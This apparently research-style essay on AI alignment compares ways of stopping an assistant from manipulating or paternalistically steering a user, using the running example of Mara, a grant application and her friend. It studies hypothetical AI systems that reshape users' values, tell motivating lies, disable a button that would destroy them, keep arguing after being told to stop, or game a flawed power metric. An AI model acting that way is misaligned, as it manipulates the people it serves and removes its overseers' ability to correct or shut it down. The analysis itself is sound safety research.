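Kosoy counts manipulating the user into a false report as a failure of the task. So the protection against manipulation comes from keeping the AI close to things the user might have done anyway, for short periods in which the user is unlikely to go wrong. A commenter worried that a far more capable AI could work towards its own distant aim through steps that each look harmless. Kosoy answered that the AI doesn't choose its steps with a distant aim in mind, because each short period is judged only by the user's assessment at its end.

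*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* accepts that the system would be safe if its predictions were accurate, but doubts that anyone can guarantee accuracy without addressing the hard problems directly. To predict consequences better than a person can, an algorithm may have to plan, and it could plan for something other than accurate predictions. Kosoy compares the approach to cryptography, where a proof covers every possible attack within its assumptions without listing them.

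Even if all of this works, the separate objective can bring paternalism back. Suppose the assistant becomes 99% sure that Mara puts the grant first. Taking over then has an average shortfall of 0.7, which is within the allowance of 1, and the highest expected utility of the listed options. The assistant will take over if it could have found such a plan among the things Mara might do herself, such as turning off her phone and pasting in a finished draft. The instruction to be as helpful as possible requires this, although the Hippocratic condition only permits it. On the one evening in a hundred when Mara would have put her friend first, she loses 70 points even though the assistant has kept to the rule.

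## What if the AI can change what the person wants?

Kosoy's assistant may not know whether Mara puts the grant or her friend first, but so far it has had no way to change her priorities. A persuasive assistant could change them, and the floor rule has an odd gap that can allow this. Suppose the assistant convinces Mara that the grant isn't worth having. She will now never apply, but the rule permits the persuasion because she could still expect to score 40 on the grant *if she pursued it*, so her attainable utility hasn't fallen.

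We could close the gap by scoring someone who starts out wanting the grant and may lose interest along the way. Mara's score then drops almost to zero, and the rule forbids the persuasion. But the rule also forbids the assistant from telling her that the grant would mean a year away from home, if this would lead her to drop the application.

### Whose goals count?

Suppose the grant is Mara's priority at the start of the evening. If the assistant does nothing, her friend's call changes her mind and she spends the evening on the phone. The assistant could instead criticise the friend until Mara stops caring about her and goes back to her draft, or it could get Mara hooked on short videos, which are easy to supply. The table gives made-up scores for how the evening turns out.

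| The assistant's action | By the goal she held before (grant) | By the goal she holds afterwards | By the goal she would have held without its influence (friend) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 5 | 80 (friend) | 80 |
| Runs down the friend | 55 | 55 (grant) | 10 |
| Gets her hooked on videos | 5 | 100 (videos) | 10 |

A maximiser would choose a different action in each column. A floor set at the score for doing nothing also gives a different answer in each. It allows all three actions under her earlier goal, forbids only running down the friend under her later goal, and allows only doing nothing under the goal she would have had anyway. So "don't leave people less able to reach their goals" has no definite meaning until somebody says which goals. The middle column also compares 100 for videos with 80 for friendship, which requires an exchange rate between them.

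*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a more everyday example. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant might have caused the change by soothing her worries, having learned that reassurance satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. She ends up truly satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified her earlier self.

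### Wanting what is easy to supply

An AI scored by how well people's later goals are met can raise its score by getting them more of what they want or by changing what they want. It will tend to favour goals that are easy to satisfy.

In another example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further showing at +100. If the AI adds up his ratings as he gives them, showing him the theories three or more times scores higher than leaving him alone.

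They also prove a more general result, for cases with two possible sets of goals where only the AI can trigger the switch and nothing reverses it. If people's ratings after the switch average more per step than the best the AI could achieve without it, an AI that adds up ratings in this way and looks far enough ahead will always make the switch. This is because a permanent gain of one point an evening eventually outweighs any one-off loss.

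A floor rule based on later goals lets the AI change what people want as long as their new goals are satisfied well enough. It therefore fails as a ban on manipulation, even though it never requires the AI to change anyone's goals and never becomes a duty to maximise.

### What people would have come to want anyway

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried using the goals people would have had without the AI's influence. Recommender systems choose what appears in a feed, usually to keep people engaged. Some tastes are more profitable because more content suits them or because strong tastes produce more engagement than mild ones. A system that plans ahead therefore has an incentive to shift its users towards those tastes.

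Ideally, "natural" tastes would be those of someone who could take in all the content and fully control how their own tastes developed. Nobody like that exists, so the researchers used a feed of random items as a stand-in. They penalised systems for recommending things that users would have liked less under their starting tastes or their natural ones. The starting tastes are a status quo baseline, and the natural tastes approximate an absence baseline.

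The table gives the average engagement per simulated user, measured by three sets of tastes.

| System | Current tastes | Starting tastes | "Natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, planning ahead raised engagement to 7.49, but the users' eventual choices were worth about nothing by their original tastes. The penalty lowered engagement to 5.28 and reversed most of the change. A real developer would have to train on a model of users learned from their past choices. With such a model, the penalty had a similar effect, lowering engagement from 6.40 to 5.48 and raising the score by original tastes from −1.24 to 5.61.

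This is good evidence that a developer can train a system to keep to such a baseline. It is weaker evidence that users would benefit, because the penalised systems were trained to raise the scores in all three columns. Carroll and colleagues also chose a simulation in which a system would do better by changing people's tastes. They acknowledge that real people's tastes depend on beliefs about the world, which the simulation leaves out.

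They combine the starting tastes with the other measures because they don't want a system that prevents people's tastes from changing. The random feed is also biased, because it reflects whatever is in the catalogue. If most videos on a site are rants, the tastes counted as "natural" will be those of someone who has watched a lot of rants.

### Harms's measure of manipulation

In 2024, Max Harms, an AI safety researcher who argues for making corrigibility an AI's only goal, proposed a measure that compares people's values with those they would hold under the null policy. It also counts any loss of power:

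**manipulation(π) = (1 + max(0, −empowerment(π))) / sim(P(V|π), P(V|π₀)) − 1**

Here π is the AI's policy, π₀ is the null policy and V is the person's values. Power is roughly how far the world responds to actions that express those values, and *empowerment* is how much more power the person has under π than under π₀. The numerator includes only losses of power.

P(V|π) gives the probability of each set of values the person might end up with under π. The function *sim* measures how similar two such distributions are, from 1 if they are identical to 0 if they don't overlap. Harms assumes that no policy can rule out any set of values, so the formula never divides by zero. *sim* could be e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

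Suppose that if the assistant does nothing, Mara is equally likely to end up valuing the grant or her friend more. After a speech from the assistant, the chances are 80% for the grant and 20% for her friend. Then

**D = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.193**

and sim is about 0.825. If the assistant also reduces her power by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, its manipulation score is 1.1/0.825 − 1, or about 0.33.

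| What the assistant does | Power lost | Similarity of values | Manipulation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces her power without changing her values | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Changes her values without reducing her power | 0 | 0.825 | 0.21 |
| Does both | 0.1 | 0.825 | 0.33 |

Harms wanted to multiply the two factors because it wasn't obvious how to weigh a change in values against a loss of power. But adding 1 to the loss of power means we have to choose a weighting again. If we measure power from 0 to 100 instead, the first row scores 10 and the second still scores 0.21. The added 1 also means that either factor is enough by itself, so a blocked call counts as manipulation even if Mara's values don't change.

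### Philosophy lessons and gambling adverts

The measure counts only losses of power but all changes in values, including changes people are glad of. Harms points out that this discourages an AI from helping people revise their values in ways they would endorse on reflection, even by talking about the history of philosophy. An AI that had taught somebody philosophy might even brainwash them into unlearning it. This is the same offsetting problem as when the AI puts the vase back on the belt, except that here it would be undoing a change in somebody's mind.

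A commenter on Harms's proposal noticed that the measure also stops the AI from defending people against other manipulators, probably even when those people ask for help. Suppose a casino's adverts would raise the chance that Mara values gambling above everything else from 10% to 60%. If her assistant does nothing, its manipulation score is 0. If it filters out the adverts, the chance stays at 10%, the similarity to the baseline falls to 0.58, and the manipulation score rises to 0.73.

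Harms agreed and thought the problem was worse. The AI couldn't even let people defend themselves with general tools it had provided, because their values would still depart from the baseline. In the extreme, it might manipulate people on behalf of whoever would otherwise have done it. If Mara already had the filter, the assistant could lower its score by talking her into gambling.

The null policy also causes problems over long periods. If an AI did nothing, its owners would presumably switch it off and build another. If the replacement would gradually have changed their values, the real AI comes closer to the baseline by making the same changes. Harms adds that this is self-reinforcing, because an AI that imitates the manipulation it expects from a replacement gives a reason to expect the replacement to manipulate people too.

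The commenter had long suspected that somebody would have to understand human values before a corrigible AI could be built, because the AI would have to avoid manipulating those values. The commenter saw essentially no progress on this problem. Harms also found the lack of progress disheartening, but still thought designers might not have to specify human values in advance. The AI itself would have to work out roughly what they are.

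### One minute at a time

Harms's fix is to compare people's values with what they would be if the AI did nothing for the present moment only. For example, an AI might have a one in 10³⁰ chance each minute of freezing for that minute. The baseline is then what Mara would value if it froze now, which is more or less what she already values, because a single frozen minute would hardly change her values. The assistant can therefore build her an advert filter when she asks for one, even though over several months her values may move a long way from those she would have had with an idle assistant.

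This is the stepwise inaction baseline applied to values, and it also fails to count delayed effects. For example, it doesn't count the effect of a book that will change Mara's mind next week, because the book doesn't change her values right away.

The measure also undercounts gradual influence. Moving Mara from 50% to 80% in one speech scores 0.21. If the assistant instead moves her by a tenth of a percentage point every minute for five hours, she ends up in the same place, but the 300 scores add up to only about 0.0007, because each small change barely affects e^(−D). A measure that grew in proportion to each change would fix this, but it would count five hours of philosophy against the assistant as heavily as five hours of propaganda that moved her equally far.

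Another commenter suggested comparing the AI's influence with that of ordinary ways of carrying out the same instruction. Somebody who asks to learn philosophy expects some influence, so the AI could influence them about as much as a typical lesson would. Harms liked the idea but worried about the details. If a propagandist paid AI systems to brainwash their users, an AI that was allowed a certain amount of influence might use it to promote the propagandist's message instead of to teach.

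### What the person would conclude after ideal reflection

Under the null policy, whatever people would have drifted into wanting counts as acceptable, even if casino adverts influenced them. A more demanding baseline is what a person would eventually conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes (May 2026), who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, considers defining an AI's influence as manipulation if it pushes people away from those conclusions, and as counsel if it pushes people towards them. By this definition, teaching philosophy would probably count as counsel and casino adverts as manipulation.

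But a ban on pushing people away from a point easily becomes a duty to push them towards it. Suppose that after ideal reflection Mara would give her friend 70% of the weight and the grant 30%. She now gives each 50%, so she is 20 points away. The ban limits her distance from the ideal to some maximum, b, and how a developer sets b matters a great deal.

- If b is 0, because the ideal itself is the baseline, the assistant has to bring her all the way to 70%.
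- If b is 20, her distance today, and adverts would move her to 40%, the assistant has to counteract them.
- If b is her distance with an idle assistant, the assistant may leave her alone, adverts or no adverts.

So this baseline prevents collapse only when combined with another. Ideal reflection sets the direction, and the idle assistant determines how far from the ideal she may end up.

Even that may not be enough when no action is neutral, as with the screen that had room for only one item at the top. Suppose a news feed must lead with one of two articles, which would move Mara slightly in opposite directions. If the feed may never move her further from the ideal, it must always pick the article that moves her closer, and enough of these choices will steer her to 70%.

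The definition also permits paternalism. A lie that moves Mara towards 70% counts as counsel, on the grounds that a wiser Mara would agree with the result. She may have no way to check this, because the AI imagined the wiser Mara.

Byrnes raises several doubts about this baseline, but admits to not having thought about them much. Ideal reflection may have no well-defined result, and somebody with infinite time to think might go mad. We might not like the result, and it is unclear how many people would arrive at true beliefs. An AI following this baseline might also refuse correction today, because it would be guided by what people would eventually conclude instead of what they say now. Byrnes wonders whether this is a definition of manipulation or a more ambitious plan to have AI learn human values. The immediate obstacle is that Byrnes has no idea how to train a brain-like AI to want something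 so abstract.

The doubt about refusing correction seems the most serious for a ban on manipulation. If Mara tells the assistant to stop arguing with her, it can answer that she would think differently after reflection, and under this baseline that is a reason to keep arguing.

### Closed shops and suffering pigs

Byrnes also criticised the comparison with an idle AI, originally writing that Harms understated how bad the comparison was, because even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied in the comments that the measure is meant to protect *terminal* values, the things people want for their own sake, and leaves their plans open to change. An AI may tell Harms that the shop is closed, which changes a plan to go there, but it shouldn't change how much Harms cares about pigs by telling intense stories about their suffering.

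Byrnes had been thinking of only two options. An AI could avoid changing what people are trying to do right now, or what they would want after ideal reflection. Harms's distinction falls between the two, and Byrnes added a note to the post saying the original criticism may have been overstated. But this goal also seemed too abstract to give to a brain-like AI.

Harms's distinction works well for the closed shop. It also lets Mara's assistant tell her that her friend is in hospital, since the news changes her plan for the evening but not how much she cares about her friend. The distinction is harder to apply to the stories about pigs. They correct a mistaken belief if the person already cares about all suffering and didn't know that pigs suffer, but they change a value if the person's concern for pigs is a value in its own right. The AI needs a detailed and correct model of the person's mind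 to know which is happening.

Harms also makes an exception for stories needed to counteract some other pressure and keep a person closer to the idle-AI baseline. So if the AI has blocked a campaign that would have made Harms care more about pigs, it has a reason to tell the stories itself.

### Eight definitions of an aligned AI

In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an AI should optimise when people's goals can change.

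| Definition | Goals that count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at each moment | Rewards a change of goals that pays off later, such as converting Bob |
| Final reward | Those held at the end | Rewards any influence that people approve of afterwards |
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Ignores later changes of mind and can reward reversing them |
| Natural shifts reward | Those people would have had at each moment with an idle AI | Gives no credit for helping people improve on those goals |
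| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at each moment | Forbids any change in how goals would have developed, which often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those held now, looking one step ahead | Rules out long campaigns but permits quick influence such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Rewards whatever serves that set, so everything depends on the choice |
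| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to hold | Forbids anything that one of these sets ranks below inaction, which often leaves only inaction |

They liken the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it. Training this way gives a chatbot an incentive to persuade raters by any available means, including flattery. Ideal reflection is a form of privileged reward.

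Serving people's original goals can also lead an AI to change them. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he hasn't pursued it and would hate the life if he did. An AI that serves his initial goals talks him into becoming a poet and keeps him at it, even though he then rates every step at −10. Natural shifts reward has the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition if the AI had done nothing. And if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first learns his goals, then under initial reward the AI keeps him that way and would convert him again if he ever lost interest.

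Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story behind an example, but not the mathematics, can make the same influence look desirable. Suppose Bob is a child who hates piano practice at first and comes to love it. The numbers could be identical to those in the conspiracy theory example, yet most people would call the piano teacher's influence good. A rule based only on the numbers has to treat the two cases alike. This is a problem for any attempt to define manipulation by choosing a baseline, because a baseline only adds another number.

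ParetoUD is the closest of the eight to a ban on making people worse off. Its first part, *unambiguous desirability*, requires

**EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ**

where θ is a state of mind the person could reach and EU_θ is how well the policy does as judged from that state of mind. This is a floor rule with a floor for each person Mara might become. If she might put either the grant or her friend first, it permits what non-obstruction permitted for those two goals, which is doing nothing or answering her questions.

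The second part requires *Pareto efficiency*, which means the AI may not choose a permitted policy if another permitted policy is better for one of these possible people and no worse for the rest. Answering questions is better for the Mara who puts the grant first and no worse for the other, so the assistant has to answer. This duty only requires improvements that no possible Mara would object to, and it doesn't require the assistant to block her call.

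"Every θ" includes states of mind that only the AI could bring about. Suppose the assistant could turn Mara into someone who resents all help. Even though it doesn't intend to, it may not answer her questions, because that version of her would rank answering below doing nothing. The better an AI is at changing minds, the more possible versions of a person have a veto, and the less it may do for the actual person. A developer could remove this veto by counting only the people Mara might become without the assistant. But the Mara whom the casino would have converted could still veto the advert filter.

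## Does protecting people's power instead of their goals prevent paternalism?

If every possible Mara has a veto, the assistant can do almost nothing, and if only one of them counts, somebody has to decide what she ought to want. Some researchers try to avoid this choice by having an AI protect or increase people's power to get whatever they decide to pursue. They accept that the AI then has a positive duty to help, but hope this won't be paternalistic, because people still choose how to use that power.

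### Queen Alice and her servants

Harms's measure of manipulation counts losses of power, so it needs a definition of power. Harms explains its definition using the example of Queen Alice, whose servants bring her meals. On a scale from −100 to 100, she rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time.

If the servants bring what Alice ordered 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time, her meals have an average rating of 44.5. Even an ignored queen would sometimes get pizza by luck, so Harms subtracts a baseline, which is the average rating Alice would give her meals if somebody with randomly chosen tastes were in her place. Each food would then be equally likely, so the baseline is (80 + 10 − 50)/3, or about 13.3. Her power is the difference, about 31. If the servants always bring what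 she orders, the average rises to 70 and her power to about 56.7.

Now suppose the servants ignore her orders, work out her favourite food from her body language, and always bring it. Alice eats pizza every day, but her power is 0. To calculate her power, Harms imagines that her order comes from her own tastes while her body language shows randomly chosen ones. These servants would follow the body language, so her order makes no difference and her meals are no better than the baseline.

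This result formally excludes a benevolent takeover. If an AI arranged the world exactly as people wished regardless of what they did, they would have no power by this measure, however much they liked the world. Similarly, when Mara's assistant takes over, she gets 90 for the grant and 10 for the friendship whatever she does, so she has no power over either. A floor on the grant score could not detect her loss of power.

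The measure also gives an AI a reason to wait for instructions. Even if it knew that somebody wanted it to shut down, it would wait to be told, because shutting down early would leave it unable to respond to any other request.

Harms draws the random tastes from a fixed distribution that favours simple ones. If the distribution instead reflected the tastes Alice was likely to have, an AI could increase her power by making her tastes more random. Even with the fixed distribution, an AI that only maximised power would reshape her values completely if that gave her more power, so Harms multiplies the gain in power by the similarity factor described earlier.

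### A baseline that rewarded ruin

In 2025 Harms withdrew the measure because of a flaw in the subtracted baseline. The flaw is easiest to see if we assume that people's orders reveal their values exactly and that the AI fully controls what happens. Power is then the average of

**v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))**

where v is the set of values used to rate the result and v′ is a randomly chosen set. The function f gives the result the AI brings about. Its first entry is the person's underlying values, which the AI might read from body language, and its second is the values their order expresses. The order usually conflicts with the underlying values in the first term, and always matches them in the subtracted term.

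Harms had expected an AI to maximise this by obeying orders. But it can score higher as follows:

1. Check whether the person's order matches their underlying values.
2. If it doesn't, obey the order. This keeps the first term high.
3. If it does, make the world as bad as possible by as many sets of values as possible. This makes the subtracted term very low, which raises the score.

When v and v′ happen to be identical, the AI ruins the world in both terms, and the two cancel out. So the AI is never penalised for ruining the world. In reality, people's orders usually match their values, so the AI would nearly always be at step 3.

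For example, suppose Alice's kitchen also has poison, which everybody rates at −100, and Alice now always orders her favourite food. With obedient servants, her power is 80 − 13.3, or 66.7. Now suppose the servants obey her only when her order conflicts with her body language, and otherwise serve poison. In the first term, her random body language favours pizza a third of the time, so the average is two thirds of 80 plus one third of −100, which is 20. In the subtracted term, her order always matches her body language, so the average is −100. Her power is therefore 20 − (−100), or 120, which is much higher than with the obedient servants, even though the poisoners would kill the real Alice at her first meal.

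As with the improvement V − b, subtracting a baseline is harmless only when the AI can't affect it. Harms's comparison with the null policy meets this condition, but the power measure doesn't, because the AI controls both of its terms. Anyone designing a measure that subtracts people's welfare should make sure that the AI can't raise the score by lowering that welfare.

Harms considered dropping the subtracted term. The AI would then have no reason to ruin anything, but when an order was ambiguous, it would do whatever suited most sets of values, which might mean gathering power for itself until the person clarified the order. Harms decided to keep the formula only as a cautionary tale, and noted that none of the other researchers who had read it seemed to have spotted the problem, though few had checked the mathematics.

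### Counting goals in bits

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure power without subtracting anything. For each goal a person might have, the AI estimates the probability V that the person would reach it if they tried. Power is then

**log₂(V₁² + V₂² + V₃² + …)**

Someone who can be sure of reaching whichever of two goals they choose has 1 bit of power, and someone with eight such goals has 3 bits. Because the probabilities are squared, goals that can't be reached reliably add less. If someone can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, each outcome has a probability of ½, so the sum of the squares is 4 × ¼ = 1 and their power is 0 bits.

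When there are several people, the formula for combining their power protects each person's last remaining choice. If the AI reduces one person's power from 1 bit to 0, it can't make up for this by giving any amount of power to someone who already has at least 1 bit.

The next table applies the formula to Mara, treating her scores as probabilities and counting only her two goals. It includes the false deadline that motivates her, with scores of 70 and 80.

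| The assistant's action | Sum of squares | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.80 | −0.32 |
| Answers questions | 0.94 | −0.09 |
| Blocks the call | 0.57 | −0.80 |
| Takes over | 0.82 | −0.29 |
| Invents a deadline that panics her | 0.68 | −0.56 |
| Invents a deadline that motivates her | 1.13 | 0.18 |

Encouragingly, blocking the call scores lowest, and answering questions scores higher than taking over. But taking over, which means Mara no longer decides anything, still scores slightly higher than leaving her alone, because the formula rewards certainty as well as choice. Heitzig and Potham note that a person with no influence has 0 bits in a predictable world and fewer than 0 if all outcomes are equally likely. The formula therefore lacks the feature that made Harms's measure attractive. Worse, the motivating lie scores highest in the table.

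The AI maximises power only softly. In Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper, each extra bit of long-term power multiplies an action's odds by 2^β, where β sets how strongly the AI maximises. At a β of 5, one bit makes an action 32 times as likely. If only Mara's power this evening mattered, the assistant would be about two and a half times as likely to tell the motivating lie as to answer her questions honestly, and about a fifth as likely to tell the lie that panics her as to answer honestly. So soft maximisation makes harmful actions less likely but, unlike a floor, doesn't forbid any of them.

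### A considerate assistant that hides the off switch

Heitzig and Potham worked out how such an AI would behave in a series of simple situations, and much of that behaviour is what people would want from an assistant. It makes binding promises about how it will react to requests, for example by labelling its buttons. In the 2025 model, people plan for the worst thing the AI hasn't ruled out, so each promise lets them plan better. The AI also avoids offering too many options, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. The best number of options is about e^b − 1, where b measures how reliably a person picks what they want. If b is 2, the AI offers about six.

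The AI also asks for confirmation. In the 2026 paper's example, a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of the result by 1%. If the AI obeys immediately, the person scores 0.89 for getting what they want. Asking once raises this to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly, so the AI asks once and then obeys.

Other results look more like paternalism. The AI gives people the means to harm themselves only if it thinks they very probably won't use them that way, since a serious injury would reduce their power later. It usually disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It normally leaves a pause button working, but might disable that too if it thinks people depend on it too much. The AI may be right about what people will be able to do afterwards, but in each case it is overruling them for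 their own good.

Heitzig and Potham also ran a small experiment. A simulated person wanted to reach a square behind a locked door, and a robot was rewarded only for the person's power. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing which square the person wanted. This shows that the approach can produce useful help, but the setup, with one person and one door, gave the robot no opportunity to be paternalistic.

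### Helping one person at another's expense

Mara's friend also loses something when the assistant blocks the call. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested what happens to bystanders when an AI tries to increase one person's power. Its grid worlds contain a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a star, and in some worlds they must touch a key first. They can stand on the star at the same time, so neither has to lose for the other to win. The assistant doesn't know what either of them wants.

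Yang and colleagues trained assistants with four measures of the user's power, such as how many different states the user could reach. On all four example boards, every measure led the assistant to take power from the bystander. On one board, the assistant pushed a box that shut the bystander in a hallway and never pulled it back, although the user would have done just as well if the assistant had stepped aside. On another, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps at a time, and it did so more often as training went on.

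Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the hallway board by moving the key and the star, and the bystander lost power in 106 of them. We can't infer from this how common the problem would be elsewhere, because they designed the board with a narrow passage and started the user in a corner to make the effect easy to see. But nobody told the assistant to harm the bystander, and the two people's rewards didn't conflict.

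Rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's power mostly solved this. In the same 106 versions, the bystander gained power in 52%, and the bystander's power did not change significantly in the rest. However, the user earned significantly less reward than with an assistant that served only the user.

Guaranteeing the bystander a minimum level of power would demand less of the assistant than maximising the sum. If that minimum were the power the bystander would have if the assistant did nothing, the rule would forbid the assistant from shutting the hallway but let it step aside. The assistant would have no duty to improve the bystander's position at the user's expense.

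### Who decides which powers matter?

Heitzig and Potham treat all goals alike so that nobody has to judge which ones are worth having. But somebody still has to list the goals, and how they divide them up can change what the AI does. Suppose Mara could write her application about any of three projects, and a developer lists these as three separate goals with the same chances. Answering her questions then gives a sum of 1.55 and blocking the call gives 1.70, so the assistant now favours blocking the call, although nothing about Mara's evening has changed.

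A developer could reduce this effect by weighting each goal by how likely Mara is to have it. Heitzig and Potham suggest something similar as a middle ground between their approach and an AI that learns what people want. With these weights, the AI would be guessing at her goals again, which the power measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, openly select the goals that count. They share the worry that an AI will shift people towards goals that are easier to satisfy, and therefore want *agency*, which they describe as the future availability of options that lead to well-being, to be a separate part of what an AI maximises. Their formula adds up

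**Uᵢ × f(gᵢ)**

over a person's goals, where f(g) combines how much goal g contributes to well-being with how well the person can achieve it. U is 1 if f(g) has not fallen since the previous step. If it has, U takes another value, chosen to penalise the loss, so that a large gain on one goal doesn't easily make up for losing another. This compares each moment with the one before, as the constantly updated status quo did, so Mara's chances with the grant count as a loss when her friend phones.

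For simplicity, Mitelut and colleagues include only goals that promote well-being. They also argue that AI systems must increasingly judge effects on agency themselves, because people can feel in control when they aren't. They think AI systems that choose people's goals could feasibly turn out safer than systems that pursue the goals people choose. The worry about false feelings of control is reasonable, and it applies to any assistant that can manipulate Mara without her noticing. But an AI that decides which of her goals are good for her, and protects only those, is a strong paternalist.

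They also suggest, more modestly, checking an AI's recommendations against basic principles such as human rights. This still involves choosing which powers matter, but people can make that choice in public and in advance, and the AI doesn't have to judge what is good for Mara in particular.

Another approach starts from the person's own values. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, defines disempowerment partly by whether people act on values that are authentically theirs. By that standard, it wouldn't matter if Mara lost an ability she had no use for. But a transcript rarely shows what somebody authentically values, so the study mainly measures the *potential* for disempowerment. It compares this to a doctor who controls both a patient's access to medicine and the patient's understanding of their own health, and who could abuse that position but may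 never do so.

### People who want fewer options

The remaining difficulty is that people often give up power on purpose. When Mara submits her application, she loses the chance to improve it. An AI that maximised her power would eventually let her submit, because a goal she could never reach would add nothing to her power. But it would have a reason to delay anything irreversible. Harms saw a similar problem when extending the older measure over time. An AI that expects people's future values to be unpredictable might refuse to use up resources, or to shut down, in case they later want something else.

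Suppose Mara asks the assistant to lock her phone until Friday, with no way for her to unlock it, because she knows she will be tempted to answer it. An AI that maximises her power has to weigh the calls she could no longer take against her better chances with the grant, and it may refuse. It would then override her decision for the sake of options she has chosen to give up.

So maximising people's power instead of their goals mostly replaces one form of paternalism with another. It can stop an AI from deciding what Mara wants and arranging it behind her back, if the measure of power gives no credit for results she didn't influence. But the AI still has a duty to bring about the best result by some standard, and it will steer her whenever her own choices lower her power score.

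A floor on power would remove the part of the trouble that comes from maximising. If the floor is the −0.32 bits Mara has with an idle assistant, the assistant is allowed to leave her alone, but not to block the call or panic her with a false deadline. It is still allowed to take over, because the formula adds the two goals together and the gain on the grant slightly outweighs the loss of the friendship. Separate floors of 40 and 80 for the two goals would forbid that. A developer who wants a floor would do better to protect each goal separately, as non-obstruction does, than to combine them into a single measure of power, though both approaches allow the lie that motivates Mara.

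## If influence cannot be avoided, must the AI use it for the person's good?

On most evenings, Mara's assistant can stay out of her decisions by doing nothing, but in some jobs an assistant can't do that. In *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a butler AI that works for Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 received a satellite warning of five nuclear missiles and decided not to pass it on. Suppose he decided this after eating porridge, and would have decided differently after eating eggs. The butler has to give him one of these breakfasts or let him go hungry, and it knows what he would decide in each case. Hunger would affect his decision too, so the butler can't avoid influencing it.

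Armstrong thinks serving eggs isn't manipulation if the butler doesn't know how they will affect Petrov's decision, and doesn't become manipulation just because the butler finds out. In his view, it becomes manipulation when someone chooses the breakfast to determine that decision. One commenter doubted that knowledge makes so little difference. They argued that someone who gives a child a deadly weapon that looks like a water pistol is responsible for any deaths, and that the more they could foresee, the closer their negligence comes to murder.

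Another commenter thought the butler should pick the breakfast that prevents a war, and would even have it take Petrov hostage if nothing else worked. Many people would agree, but the butler would be steering Petrov for everyone else's sake, so this isn't paternalism. To test for paternalism, suppose instead that breakfast affects only Petrov's career. He will retire this year if he eats eggs, stay on if he eats porridge, and resign in a temper if he goes hungry.

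An engineer could still calculate the baseline b by treating "no breakfast" as doing nothing. But it is hard to see why the decision Petrov makes when hungry should count as what he would have chosen without interference.

### The argument from the cafeteria

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, a legal scholar and an economist, start from the same difficulty. The director of a cafeteria notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could arrange the food to make customers best off, at random, to make them as obese as possible, or to match what they would choose on their own. Opponents of paternalism want the last of these, which is a kind of absence baseline. Sunstein and Thaler think it often doesn't exist. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

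1. Somebody has to choose the order of the food, or the default on a form.
2. Every order affects what people choose.
3. No order is neutral, because people often have no settled preference that existed before the order did.
4. Someone who has to influence people one way or another should choose the influence that makes them better off.
5. So the director should arrange the food for her customers' good.

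The duty to maximise comes from the fourth step. The first three show only that b has no obvious value, which leaves a floor rule unfinished but does not turn it into a duty to maximise. The fourth adds a new standard, the person's welfare, and without a floor that standard favours the best available option. In the cafeteria example, the director could instead rule out the harmful arrangements and pick the cheapest of the rest, or ask her customers to vote. The fourth step seems harmless there because the only alternatives given are arranging the food at random and deliberately making customers obese.

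Even with the fourth step, Sunstein and Thaler's mandate is narrower than a duty to maximise. They want opting out to be possible, and usually easy. Mara's assistant could put her draft at the top of her screen, but it couldn't secretly block her friend's call, because she can't opt out of something she doesn't know about.

### Do people have preferences of their own?

The evidence for the second step is strong. Sunstein and Thaler report that when employers enrolled new staff in a retirement savings plan unless they opted out, initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86%. In New Jersey, where the default car insurance was cheaper but gave no right to sue, only about 20% of drivers paid for the full right. In Pennsylvania, where the default included that right, 75% kept it.

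The third step is less secure because it depends on why defaults are powerful. Sunstein and Thaler give four explanations: people may take the default as advice, fail to get round to changing it, value what they already have, or lack a clear preference. They say it doesn't greatly matter which is right, which is true for the second step but not for the third.

Sunstein and Thaler give an example from their own employer, the University of Chicago. By default, staff paid for parking out of untaxed income. Everybody seems to have preferred this, since parking cost up to $1,200 a year. But Sunstein and Thaler suspect that if staff had needed to return a form, many would have lost it, probably including the two of them. The staff had a clear preference and were bad at paperwork, so the university could give them what they wanted.

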